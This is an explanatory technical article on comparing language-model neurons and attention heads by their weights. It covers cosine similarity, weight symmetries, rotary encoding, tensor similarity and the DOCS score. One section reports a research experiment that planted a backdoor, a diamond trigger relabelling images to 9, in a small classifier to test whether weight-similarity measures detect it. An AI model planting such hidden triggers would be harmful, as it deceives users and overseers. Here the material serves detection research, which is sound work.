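# Comparing feed-forward neurons and attention heads across language models by their weights

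## Neurons and attention heads as sets of weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most language models today are transformers, stacks of layers in which attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. Training sets the weights, the numbers inside these layers, which are arranged in matrices. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the model computes from a given text. One can therefore compare two models either by running both on the same text and looking at the intermediate numbers, or by comparing their weight matrices directly. Comparing weights needs no test sentences and covers every part of a model, including parts that the model would never use on a given text. However, the matrices are not labeled, so it takes some care to see which numbers belong together.

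### The residual stream

For every token in a text, a transformer carries along a vector of d numbers, the residual stream; d is the width of the model. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. In the simplified form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, one block of a transformer turns the stream r into

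r′ = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r)

where Attn is the attention layer and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") is another name for the feed-forward layer. To "read" from the stream is to take dot products with it, and to "write" is to add a vector to it.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that in real blocks the feed-forward layer reads the stream after the attention layer has added its output, and that modern models normalise the stream before each of these layers. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Analysts can fold these factors into the next weight matrix without changing the result, but only some do, which is one reason two people can get slightly different similarity scores from the same model file.

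### Feed-forward neurons

The plain feed-forward layer has two matrices. Write U for the first, with one row per neuron, and D for the second, with one column per neuron. For a stream vector x (already normalised) the layer computes

FFN(x) = D σ(Ux) = Σⱼ σ(Uⱼ·x) Dⱼ

Here σ is a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer applies it to each number separately. In the sum on the right, neuron j takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector Uⱼ, applies σ, multiplies its output vector Dⱼ by the result, and adds the product to the stream. σ(Uⱼ·x) is the neuron's activation, which varies from token to token while Uⱼ and Dⱼ stay fixed. In older models such as GPT-2, each neuron also has a bias, a single number added before σ is applied. Many recent models omit it.

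The curve σ is also why a single row is worth studying. Ferrando and colleagues explain that without it, one could rotate the hidden numbers between the two matrices, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output. Individual rows would then be arbitrary. Because σ acts on each number separately, the second matrix can no longer undo such a rotation, so neuron j is a real unit of the computation.

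Most recent models use a gated layer, which has three matrices:

FFN(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)) = Σⱼ σ(Gⱼ·x) (Uⱼ·x) Dⱼ

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two input vectors, a gate vector Gⱼ and an "up" vector Uⱼ, as well as its output vector. In the common variant SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, also called SiLU, which multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ). Papers often use σ for the logistic function alone. Model files usually label the three matrices gate, up and down, and *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) uses the same names.

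For example, if Gⱼ·x is 2 and Uⱼ·x is −3, the activation is about 1.76 × (−3), or −5.3, so the neuron subtracts 5.3 times Dⱼ from the stream. If Gⱼ·x is −4 instead, the gate's value is only about −0.07 and the activation is about 0.2, so the neuron adds very little to the stream. Unlike a plain ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can therefore add either a large positive or a large negative multiple of its output vector.

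Shazeer (2020) introduced the gated layer to transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, which compared several versions at equal parameter counts and found lower prediction error for the gated ones. He had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU. Google's Gemma uses GeGLU, a close relative with a slightly different activation curve.

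### Attention heads

A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time, while attention heads move information between tokens. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Each head has a query, key, value and output matrix, written W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The first three each reduce a residual stream vector from d numbers to a much smaller head size k, often 64 or 128, and the output matrix maps the result back to d numbers.

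Take a head at token i. It computes a query vector W_Q xᵢ from that token's stream, and a key vector W_K xⱼ for token i itself and every token before it. The dot product of query and key, divided by √k, is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares aᵢⱼ that add up to one. Finally the head takes the value vectors W_V xⱼ, mixes them in those proportions, multiplies by W_O and adds the result to the stream of token i. Put together:

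scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √k

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues concluded from this algebra that a head's query, key, value and output matrices matter only through the two bracketed products. The QK product, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV product, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes once it attends there. The formula leaves out position, and schemes for encoding word order complicate the QK side. Model files store the four matrices separately because running a model with the products multiplied out would be very slow. But different pairs of W_Q and W_K can give the same product, so comparing the stored matrices may show a difference that has no effect on the head.

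A model file normally stores the heads of a layer together, so each head is a block of k consecutive rows in the query, key and value matrices and a block of k columns in the output matrix. Papers also use different but equivalent conventions for rows and columns. Elhage and colleagues multiply matrices from the left, as above, whereas Ferrando and colleagues treat the stream as a row vector, so their input vectors are columns of the weight matrices and their QK product is W_Q W_Kᵀ.

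Shazeer's test model, of width 768, gives a sense of the sizes. The table follows from his layer dimensions.

| Unit | What belongs to it | Numbers per unit | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neuron | input vector, output vector | 1,536 | 3,072 |
| Gated neuron | gate, up and output vectors | 2,304 | 2,048 |
| Attention head | blocks of 64 vectors in each of four matrices | 196,608 | 12 |

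Both kinds of feed-forward layer have about 4.7 million weights, because Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to offset the extra matrix. A head has far more weights than a neuron. Each of its matrices contains 64 parameter vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as a neuron's input vector, but one of these vectors has little meaning alone.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of likeness between two parameter vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

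cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Let a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each has length 3, so their cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. With c = (2, −2, 1), the dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so a and c are at right angles. Doubling a to (2, 4, 4) doesn't change its cosine with any other vector, because the measure ignores length. How large a cosine must be to be meaningful depends on how many entries the vectors have, because two random vectors with many entries are nearly always close to right angles.

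Cosines can also compare the vectors within a single neuron. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) computed the cosines between the gate, up and output vectors of each neuron in 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. A cosine near 1 between the up and output vectors means that the neuron, with its gate open, adds more of the direction it responds to, while a cosine near −1 means that it removes that direction. The median of this cosine was positive in the earlier layers and negative towards the end in all 12 models. Many neurons had gate and up vectors roughly at right angles, so the two are not interchangeable, and a comparison between models has to compare gate vectors with gate vectors and up vectors with up vectors.

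To compare two whole layers, a researcher computes the cosine of every vector in one layer's matrix with every vector in the other's. Two plain layers of the size Shazeer used give over nine million cosines for the input vectors alone, so the researcher needs a rule for summarizing them. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) introduces one such rule, Distribution of Cosine Similarity, which is based on each vector's best match in the other matrix. Min and Wang applied it to the matrices of whole layers, so their scores for attention matrices do not compare individual heads.

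### Similar weights, similar activations, similar attention maps

Weight similarity compares fixed numbers and needs no text. Representational similarity can change with the text because it compares activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes that text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, for example, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens and correlated neurons' activations across the models to find pairs that fire on the same inputs. They studied the neurons' weight vectors separately.

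An attention head is distinct from its attention map, which is the table of shares aᵢⱼ for a particular text, with one row and one column per token. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) uses separate measures for neurons, whole layers and attention maps. It computes all of them by running the models on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, and does not compare weights.

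Two components can be alike in one of these ways and differ in another. Suppose the third coordinate of the stream is zero throughout some text. Neurons with input vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) then have identical activations on that text, although the cosine between the vectors is only 0.27. Conversely, two neurons with the same input vector will fire differently if they are in layers that receive different streams. Two heads with the same QK product and the same input have the same attention map, but they may write different things to the stream because the map does not depend on the OV product.

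The term "attention pattern" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Elhage and colleagues, like most authors, use it for the attention map. Min and Wang also use it this way in their introduction, but when they define DOCS they use it for the columns of attention weight matrices. Each column is a parameter vector. A high DOCS score between two query matrices therefore means that the matrices contain similar vectors, and does not show which words the heads attend to.

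### Why layers can have similar activations and different weights

Min and Wang argue that, for transformers in particular, we cannot infer that layers have similar weights from the similarity of their activations. The reason is the residual connection, the "+ r" in the block equation. A layer with weights W receives x and outputs y = F(x, W) + x, which includes x unchanged. The next layer takes y as its input, so the two layers receive correlated inputs. Since F depends on its input, what the layers compute can also be correlated, even if their weights are unrelated.

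Much of the stream can carry over from layer to layer. If the stream has length 10 and each layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to everything already there, the cosine between the original stream and the stream after one layer is 10/√109, or 0.96. After ten layers the cosine with the original is still 0.73, even though the vectors the layers added are all at right angles to each other.

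Untrained models provide similar evidence. Wu and colleagues found high representational similarity between the layers within GPT-2 and within XLNet, another early transformer, when the models' weights were still random. The bottom layers of trained models also resembled many layers of random ones, perhaps, they suggested, because a random model passes information upwards without changing it much. Random weights in different layers are unrelated, so similar weights can't explain the similarity between a random model's layers.

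Min and Wang add a striking case where a pattern in the weights did not appear in the activations. In Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, DOCS scores for the up matrices matched layer 9 with layer 25, layer 10 with layer 26, layer 11 with layer 27, and so on. It looks as if someone had copied a run of layers, possibly to save training costs. Activation similarity on several input sentences was fairly uniform and showed no sign of the repetition. Part of this contrast may come from the choice of score, because Min and Wang used DOCS for the weights and linear CKA for the activations.

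This argument applies only to layers of the same model, which share a residual stream. Separate models don't share one, so any agreement between their activations must have another explanation. The simplest is that both models are processing the same words, which is how Wu and colleagues explained why the lower layers of different architectures looked more alike than the higher ones.

### Shared ancestors and independent training

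How one can compare the weights of two models depends on whether they share an ancestor. They do when developers take one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and train it further, perhaps in two directions. The most common example is a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which starts from the base model's weights and learns to follow requests. Further training changes the weights but keeps the neurons in the same order, so neuron 117 of layer 5 in the base model is still neuron 117 of layer 5 afterwards. One can therefore meaningfully subtract one model's matrix from the other's, or compute cosine similarities position by position.

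The second situation is independent training, where each model started from its own random weights. The five GPT-2 models of Gurnee and colleagues are a very favourable case for comparison, because they share an architecture and training data and differ only in random seed. Even so, the order of neurons within a layer depends on the starting weights, so neuron 117 in one model has no special relation to neuron 117 in another. The residual stream has no fixed axes either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, although normalisation complicates this somewhat in real models. A raw cosine near zero between two independently trained models is therefore weak evidence that they differ, because the same neuron may have a different index and be expressed in different coordinates. A fair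 comparison first requires a common coordinate system. If the models' widths differ, the raw cosine is undefined, since a vector of 768 numbers has no dot product with one of 1,024.

In both situations the method needs the model's weights. Min and Wang, like Gerstner and Schütze, worked with open models, whose developers publish the weights. Outsiders can often use a closed model only through an interface that returns text, which gives them no matrices to compare. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives the weights to, can make these comparisons on such a model.

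## Weight changes that leave a model's behaviour unchanged

A function-preserving change, or symmetry, alters a model's weights but leaves its output the same for every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes this strict sense from weaker ones, where only the loss or the outputs on particular data stay the same. Transformers have several strict symmetries. Some barely affect the cosines between weight vectors, while others can reduce a cosine from 1 to nearly 0.

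### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Then

U′ = PU,  D′ = DPᵀ

gives the same layer with its neurons in a different order. Any biases have to move with their neurons, and in a gated layer so do the gate vectors (G′ = PG). Three neurons have 6 possible orders. For the 3,072 neurons of Shazeer's plain layer, the number of orders has more than 9,000 digits.

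Reordering leaves the vectors intact, so each one still has a perfect match, with a cosine of 1, in the other matrix. A position-by-position comparison will miss these matches, but a score based on best matches, such as DOCS, will find them.

Gated neurons can also trade length between two of their vectors. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the rule, which in the notation used so far is

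Uⱼ′ = sⱼUⱼ,  Dⱼ′ = Dⱼ/sⱼ

for any number sⱼ other than zero. In the earlier example, with Gⱼ·x = 2 and Uⱼ·x = −3, the neuron subtracted 5.3 times Dⱼ from the stream. With sⱼ = −2, the up vector gives 6 instead of −3 and the activation is 10.6, but the output vector is now −Dⱼ/2, so the neuron still subtracts 5.3 times Dⱼ.

The gate vector cannot be rescaled in this way because its activation function, SiLU, is not linear. Doubling the input from 2 to 4 raises the output from 1.76 to 3.93, which is more than double, and no fixed factor in another matrix could correct for this at every input.

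Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so a positive sⱼ has no effect on it. A negative sⱼ reverses both the up and output vectors, which changes their cosines with the originals from 1 to −1. In a comparison of two gated layers, a cosine of −1 is therefore as good a match as 1 for the up and output vectors if both are reversed together, but not for the gate vectors.

In plain layers, the freedom to change a neuron's weights depends on the activation curve. A ReLU neuron allows rescaling by positive numbers only. Tanh is symmetric about zero, so the signs of a neuron's input and output vectors can both be flipped. GELU, the curve in GPT-2, allows neither change. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, add that a ReLU neuron can be split in two, for example into copies that supply 30% and 70% of its original output, so layers with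 different numbers of neurons can compute the same function. ReLU layers can also have less obvious symmetries, such as when a neuron never fires and its output vector can therefore be anything.

### Reordering heads and mixing the vectors inside them

The outputs of attention heads are also summed, so reordering the heads within a layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged as long as each head's four matrices move together. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 possible orders.

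Inside a head there is much more freedom. Since the query and key matrices matter only through the QK product, and the value and output matrices only through the OV product, one can choose any invertible k × k matrices M and N and set

W_Q′ = M W_Q,  W_K′ = M⁻ᵀ W_K

W_V′ = N W_V,  W_O′ = W_O N⁻¹

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. The changes cancel in the products. For the QK product, W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the OV product works out the same way. If the query and key projections have biases, these change along with the weights.

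This changes raw cosines far more than reordering does, because each new row is a mixture of old rows. Suppose that k is 64 and the rows of W_Q are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Some rotations in 64 dimensions have only 1/8 and −1/8 as entries. After such a rotation, the head attends exactly as before, but every new row has a cosine of 0.125 or −0.125 with every old row, so no query row has a close match in the original matrix.

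The simplest choice of M multiplies the query matrix by a number and divides the key matrix by it. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, used this rescaling to test a common method that ranks heads by importance using the size of the loss gradient for each head's weights. In a DistilBERT model, factors between 0.159 and 4.53 completely reversed the ranking of 12 heads. No prediction changed, and the outputs differed by at most 0.000008, which is rounding error. Kim then took two equivalent versions of an ELECTRA classifier and removed 22 heads from each according to the ranking. The two sets of removed heads differed by four heads, and the pruned models had accuracies of 51% and 95%. Kim measured gradients, but the same caution applies to cosines, because a number computed from the separate matrices can depend heavily on which of the equivalent pairs of matrices represents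 the head.

If a head's matrices have full rank, no other kind of change to them preserves their products. Kim shows that an invertible matrix always connects two pairs of full-rank matrices with the same product. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, give the corresponding result for whole attention layers. If two layers without position encoding compute the same function on every input, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying the maps M and N turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads share a QK product, which holds for almost all weights. It covers a single layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a whole deep model.

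### Rotary position encoding and shared keys

Most recent language models tell tokens apart by position with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which removes most of the freedom in the QK product. RoPE groups the k entries of each query and key into k/2 pairs, and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Write Rₙ for the matrix that makes these turns for n positions. The score between tokens i and j becomes

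scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ W_K xⱼ / √k

The rotation is now between the query and key matrices. If we apply M as before, the middle of the formula becomes Mᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ M⁻ᵀ, which equals Rⱼ₋ᵢ only if Mᵀ commutes with the rotation. This must hold for every distance between tokens.

Tran and colleagues prove that the only such matrices rotate and scale each rotary pair separately. Each pair has its own 2 × 2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), where a and b are not both zero. The matching key rows are rotated by the same angle and scaled by the inverse factor. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same form and notes that it requires RoPE to rotate every pair at a different speed. Pairs with the same speed could be mixed with each other. RoPE is not applied to the values, so the map N inside the OV product can still be any invertible matrix.

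The 45-degree turn is a good example of what remains. Take a rotary pair of query rows, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the matching key rows, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Turning both pairs by 45 degrees gives

- query rows (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)
- key rows (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71)

If the residual stream is (2, 1, 0, 0) at the attending token and (0, 0, 1, 3) at the other, then before the 45-degree rotation the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 3), with a dot product of 5. After the rotation, the query is (0.71, 2.12) and the key is (−1.41, 2.83), and the dot product is still −1 + 6 = 5. If the tokens are far enough apart for RoPE to turn the key by 90 degrees relative to the query, the dot product is −5 with both the old and new weights. Attention is the same at every distance, but each query row's cosine with its best match among the old rows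 falls from 1 to 0.71.

For an orthonormal pair of rows, a 45-degree rotation is the worst case, since any other angle brings each new row closer to one of the old ones. The drop in similarity can be larger when the two rows already resemble each other. If their cosine is 0.9, the same rotation produces one row whose cosine with either original row is only 0.22, ignoring sign.

To save memory, many models also use grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that any rescaling of the shared key must be matched in every query head of the group. The same is true of rotations, as Bento and Seabra (2026) explain for the shared values in *Gauge Quant*. Grouping also limits reordering. Query heads can change places within a group, and whole groups can change places, but a single head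 can't move to another group without its key and value.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts how many numbers can be chosen freely without changing the model's behaviour. With H heads of size k, the QK products allow H·k² free numbers. RoPE reduces k² to k, and sharing keys among heads replaces H with the number of groups. For 32 heads of size 128 in 8 groups, the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024. Raw query and key matrices are therefore easier to compare in a recent model than in GPT-2, but the value and output matrices remain almost as ambiguous.

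### Rotating the whole residual stream

All the changes so far take place inside a layer, but a rotation of the residual stream affects every layer at once. RMSNorm, the most common normalisation method in recent models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. It also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so one first has to fold the gains into the next matrix. If γ is the list of gains, a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes W diag(γ), and the remaining normalisation has no learned parameters.

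LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. Li and Shen show how to build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and move the bias into the next layer's bias, which gives an equivalent model with plain RMSNorm.

Now let Ω be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and c any positive number, and replace the stream r by cΩr throughout. The model computes the same function if

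- every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WΩᵀ
- every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes cΩW

The embedding table counts as a writer, and the matrix that produces the final predictions counts as a reader. Every writer's output is in the new coordinates, so the outputs still add up correctly. Normalisation then removes c, and the reader's Ωᵀ undoes the rotation.

Each neuron's input vector Uⱼ becomes ΩUⱼ, and for a typical rotation in hundreds of dimensions the old and new vectors are almost at right angles. Looking for each neuron's best match doesn't help, because every vector in the model rotates together. Theus and colleagues also show that Ω can be a tall rectangular matrix, which widens the model, for example from 768 to 1,024, without changing its function.

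In practice, "the same function" means the same up to rounding. Bento and Seabra used rotations to prepare models for storage at low precision. Their smaller test model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 9.56 after ordinary fine-tuning, and so did the version with rotations. Rounding the weights to four bits raised the perplexity to 27.69 without rotations but only to 16.76 with them, because the rotations changed the numbers being rounded.

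### What low and high similarity can tell us

If thousands of vectors in two large matrices have high raw cosine similarity, the matrices very probably have a common history, because neither chance nor an arbitrary rotation is likely to produce that many close matches. The matrices could still compute different things, because cosine similarity ignores length, and doubling the length of a gate vector changes what the neuron computes.

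Low similarity between two models' raw weights may mean that the models compute different functions, or only that their weights are in different coordinates. To tell these apart, one can search for the function-preserving change that makes the weights most similar, or compare quantities that such changes don't affect.

The QK and OV products are the natural quantities for an attention head within one set of residual coordinates, so Theus and colleagues treat them as the standard description of a head. With RoPE, the product W_Qᵀ W_K describes only the score at distance zero. Two heads can agree there and differ at other distances, so a complete comparison also needs W_Qᵀ Rₙ W_K for nonzero distances n.

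If the residual coordinates differ, the products rotate with the stream, but their singular values stay the same. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and rotating the input or output does not change them. The following table lists what happens to several quantities, assuming that normalisation gains have already been absorbed.

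| Quantity | Unaffected by | Changed by |
|---|---|---|
| Best-match cosines between neurons' vectors | reordering; rescaling, apart from sign | stream rotation |
| QK and OV products of a head | maps inside the head | stream rotation |
| Singular values of those products | maps inside the head; stream rotation | a change in the stream's scale (OV only, by one common factor) |
| Singular values of one head's query matrix | rotations inside the head; stream rotation | other invertible maps inside the head |
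| Singular values of the gate matrix | reordering; up–down rescaling; stream rotation | – |
| Cosine between a neuron's gate and up vectors | reordering; stream rotation | rescaling by a negative number, which flips its sign |

These quantities are robust because they leave information out. In the 45-degree example, the two query rows have singular values of 1 and 1 both before and after the turn, but so do any two orthonormal rows, including rows that read completely different parts of the stream. Different singular values for two heads' products can therefore show that the heads differ, at least once the stream's scale is fixed, but equal values don't show that the heads are the same.

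### Why fine-tuned models keep their ancestor's coordinates

Fine-tuning usually doesn't move a model from one equivalent set of weights to another, so comparing the raw weights of a model and its descendants is still useful. Training changes weights in small steps. To exchange two neurons whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, it would have to move each vector a distance of 1.41, which is more than its own length. The exchange would leave the loss unchanged, so minimising the loss doesn't push the weights towards it.

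Rotations and rescalings are different because they can be gradual. But the loss is constant along these directions, so its gradient has no component along them, and plain gradient descent with small steps drifts very little in these directions. The optimizers that developers use don't follow the gradient exactly, so some drift is possible.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls all weights towards zero, favours some weight settings over others that produce the same behaviour. Bento and Seabra note that it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which rotations preserve but other invertible maps generally do not. It therefore favours query and key matrices of similar size over a very large one paired with a very small one. Consistent with this, Kim found that rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 was enough to make the paired matrices equal in size in eight public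 checkpoints, so a pretrained model has little imbalance left for fine-tuning to correct.

Checkpoints that share an ancestor may not share coordinates if one has been through a compression tool. Kim points out that several compression methods deliberately rescale or rotate a model's weights to make them easier to round or trim. The choice of coordinates can also affect later training. Suppose someone multiplies a head's query matrix by a factor, divides its key matrix by the same factor, and then trains both the original and the modified model further. Kim's formula for a step of gradient descent weights the two matrices' contributions by the square of the factor and the inverse of that square, so the two models' QK products generally differ after a single step.

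### Tensor similarity

For one class of networks, it is possible to remove the problem of coordinates altogether. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, introduced tensor similarity, which measures from the weights alone how alike two functions are. It works for multilinear networks, which contain only multiplications and additions. The feed-forward layer of such a network is a gated layer without the activation curve:

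FFN(x) = D((Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, and one can collect all the coefficients in a three-dimensional table, or tensor:

Aᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Gₕⱼ Uₕₖ

Here h runs over the neurons. Since the formula adds them up, their order has no effect on A, and neither does any rescaling that cancels within a neuron. (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add a constant 1 to the input, so that the table also includes simpler terms.)

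The one remaining ambiguity is the order of the gate and up vectors. A neuron with gate vector (1, 0) and up vector (0, 1) computes x₁x₂. Exchanging the two vectors gives x₂x₁, which is the same function, but it moves the coefficient to a different cell of the table, so the cosine between the two tables is 0. Averaging each table over the order of its inputs removes the ambiguity. Both neurons then have ½ in each of the two cells, and the cosine is 1.

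Tensor similarity is the cosine between two such tables, with an additional weighting M that determines how much each combination of entries counts:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The lengths in the denominator use the same weighting. The central theorem is that the similarity equals 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. This follows because a cosine is 1 only when two vectors point in the same direction, and averaged tables correspond one to one with polynomials, so equal tables mean equal functions.

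With the weighting used in the experiments, the numerator equals the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The formula gives this average exactly, without sampling. For example, the functions x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 1/3. They depend on different inputs, but their similarity is above zero because both functions are never negative.

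The full table for a deep network would be far too large to store, so the algorithm works through the layers one at a time, carrying a small matrix of dot products from each to the next. It also averages over input order within each layer rather than across the whole network. *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a post about the paper of the same title, calls the result "a very tight approximation".

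#### The experiments

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then gave it a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only when a trigger is present. They added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and changed those images' labels to 9. The network answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond and classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

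They saved checkpoints before and after adding the backdoor and scored each measure by how clearly it separated the two groups. The score is the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
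| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs on images with the diamond give the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger could run that test. Tensor similarity can be used without knowing the trigger, but its lead over the raw cosine is moderate, and getting the figure of 0.43 requires knowing which digit to look at. The post concedes that this "would be cheating", but adds that one could trace the change to the parameters responsible, which would mostly concern digit 9.

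A second experiment, on forgetting, trained the same kind of network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time up to 9. Later stages removed 9 from the training data and then brought it back. In the part of the tensor that produces the answer 9, the checkpoints from before 9 was introduced resembled the one from after its removal, and all of these were orthogonal to the checkpoints from stages that included 9. This pattern was much weaker in the raw cosine and in a comparison of outputs.

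In the third experiment, a one-layer network learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Small networks on this task first memorise the training pairs, and their accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only later, when they find a general method. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed three periods: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept reorganising after the jump in accuracy, until close to the end of the 100,000 training steps.

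Most of these comparisons are between checkpoints of a single training run, which already share coordinates, so they do not test the measure's main theoretical advantage, that it ignores differences in coordinates. In the one comparison that does, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took a separate network with a different random seed and computed how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9. They compared this change with the checkpoints from the forgetting experiment. The similarity fell when 9 was removed and rose again when 9 returned, so the measure could detect the same piece of learning in an independently trained network.

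They also trained a small language model of 2.9 million parameters, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, on about 3.9 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed sharp transitions between periods of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. According to the post, they did not investigate what those transitions correspond to.

#### Random inputs and ordinary models

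A reader of the post objected that the measure gives too much weight to inputs that never occur. Almost all possible inputs are random strings, so two models could behave identically on real text and still get a low score because they respond differently to nonsense. The reply was that this is "a feature (not a bug)". That makes sense for finding backdoors, since a trigger may well never appear in ordinary text. The objection is stronger if the goal is to learn whether two models handle English in the same way. According to the reply, one can also choose a different weighting M, such as one based on the statistics of a real dataset. This would bring the score closer to behaviour on real text but make it depend on the choice of data, which the method was meant to avoid.

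A more serious limit is that standard language models are not multilinear. Softmax, SiLU and the usual normalisation use operations other than multiplication and addition, so there is no finite table of coefficients to compare. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear models can perform about as well as standard ones, but one would have to train a model in this form from the start. They doubt that any single measure for today's networks could be independent of data, unaffected by symmetries and fast to compute. Comparisons of open models such as Llama and Qwen therefore have to use scores that depend partly on coordinates.

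## Similarity scores for weight matrices and their chance levels

Each feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons, so comparing the up vectors of two layers gives about 206 million cosines. Interpreting a score that summarizes them requires knowing its chance level, the score that two unrelated matrices of the same shape would get. Here the chance level is about 0.06 for DOCS and about 0.78 for linear CKA, the usual score for comparing activations.

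### How DOCS works

Min and Wang start with two matrices X and Y, whose columns are the parameter vectors. They compute the cosine of every column of X with every column of Y,

Cⱼₖ = Xⱼ·Yₖ / (|Xⱼ| |Yₖ|)

and keep only the best match of each vector, ignoring sign:

s(Xⱼ) = maxₖ |Cⱼₖ|,  s(Yₖ) = maxⱼ |Cⱼₖ|

Suppose each matrix has three columns, with these cosines:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
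| X₁ | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| X₂ | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| X₃ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Best match | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | |

The next step is to fit a Gumbel distribution to each list of best matches. This is a standard model for the largest of many random numbers. Its density is

f(x) = (1/β) exp(−z − e⁻ᶻ), with z = (x − u)/β

where the location u is the peak of the curve and the scale β is its spread. The fit picks the u and β that make the observed values most probable. DOCS is the average of the two locations, (u_X + u_Y)/2. In the example the locations are 0.59 and 0.53, so DOCS is 0.56. Both are lower than the plain averages of the lists (0.70 and 0.67), because a Gumbel curve has a long right tail and its peak lies below its mean.

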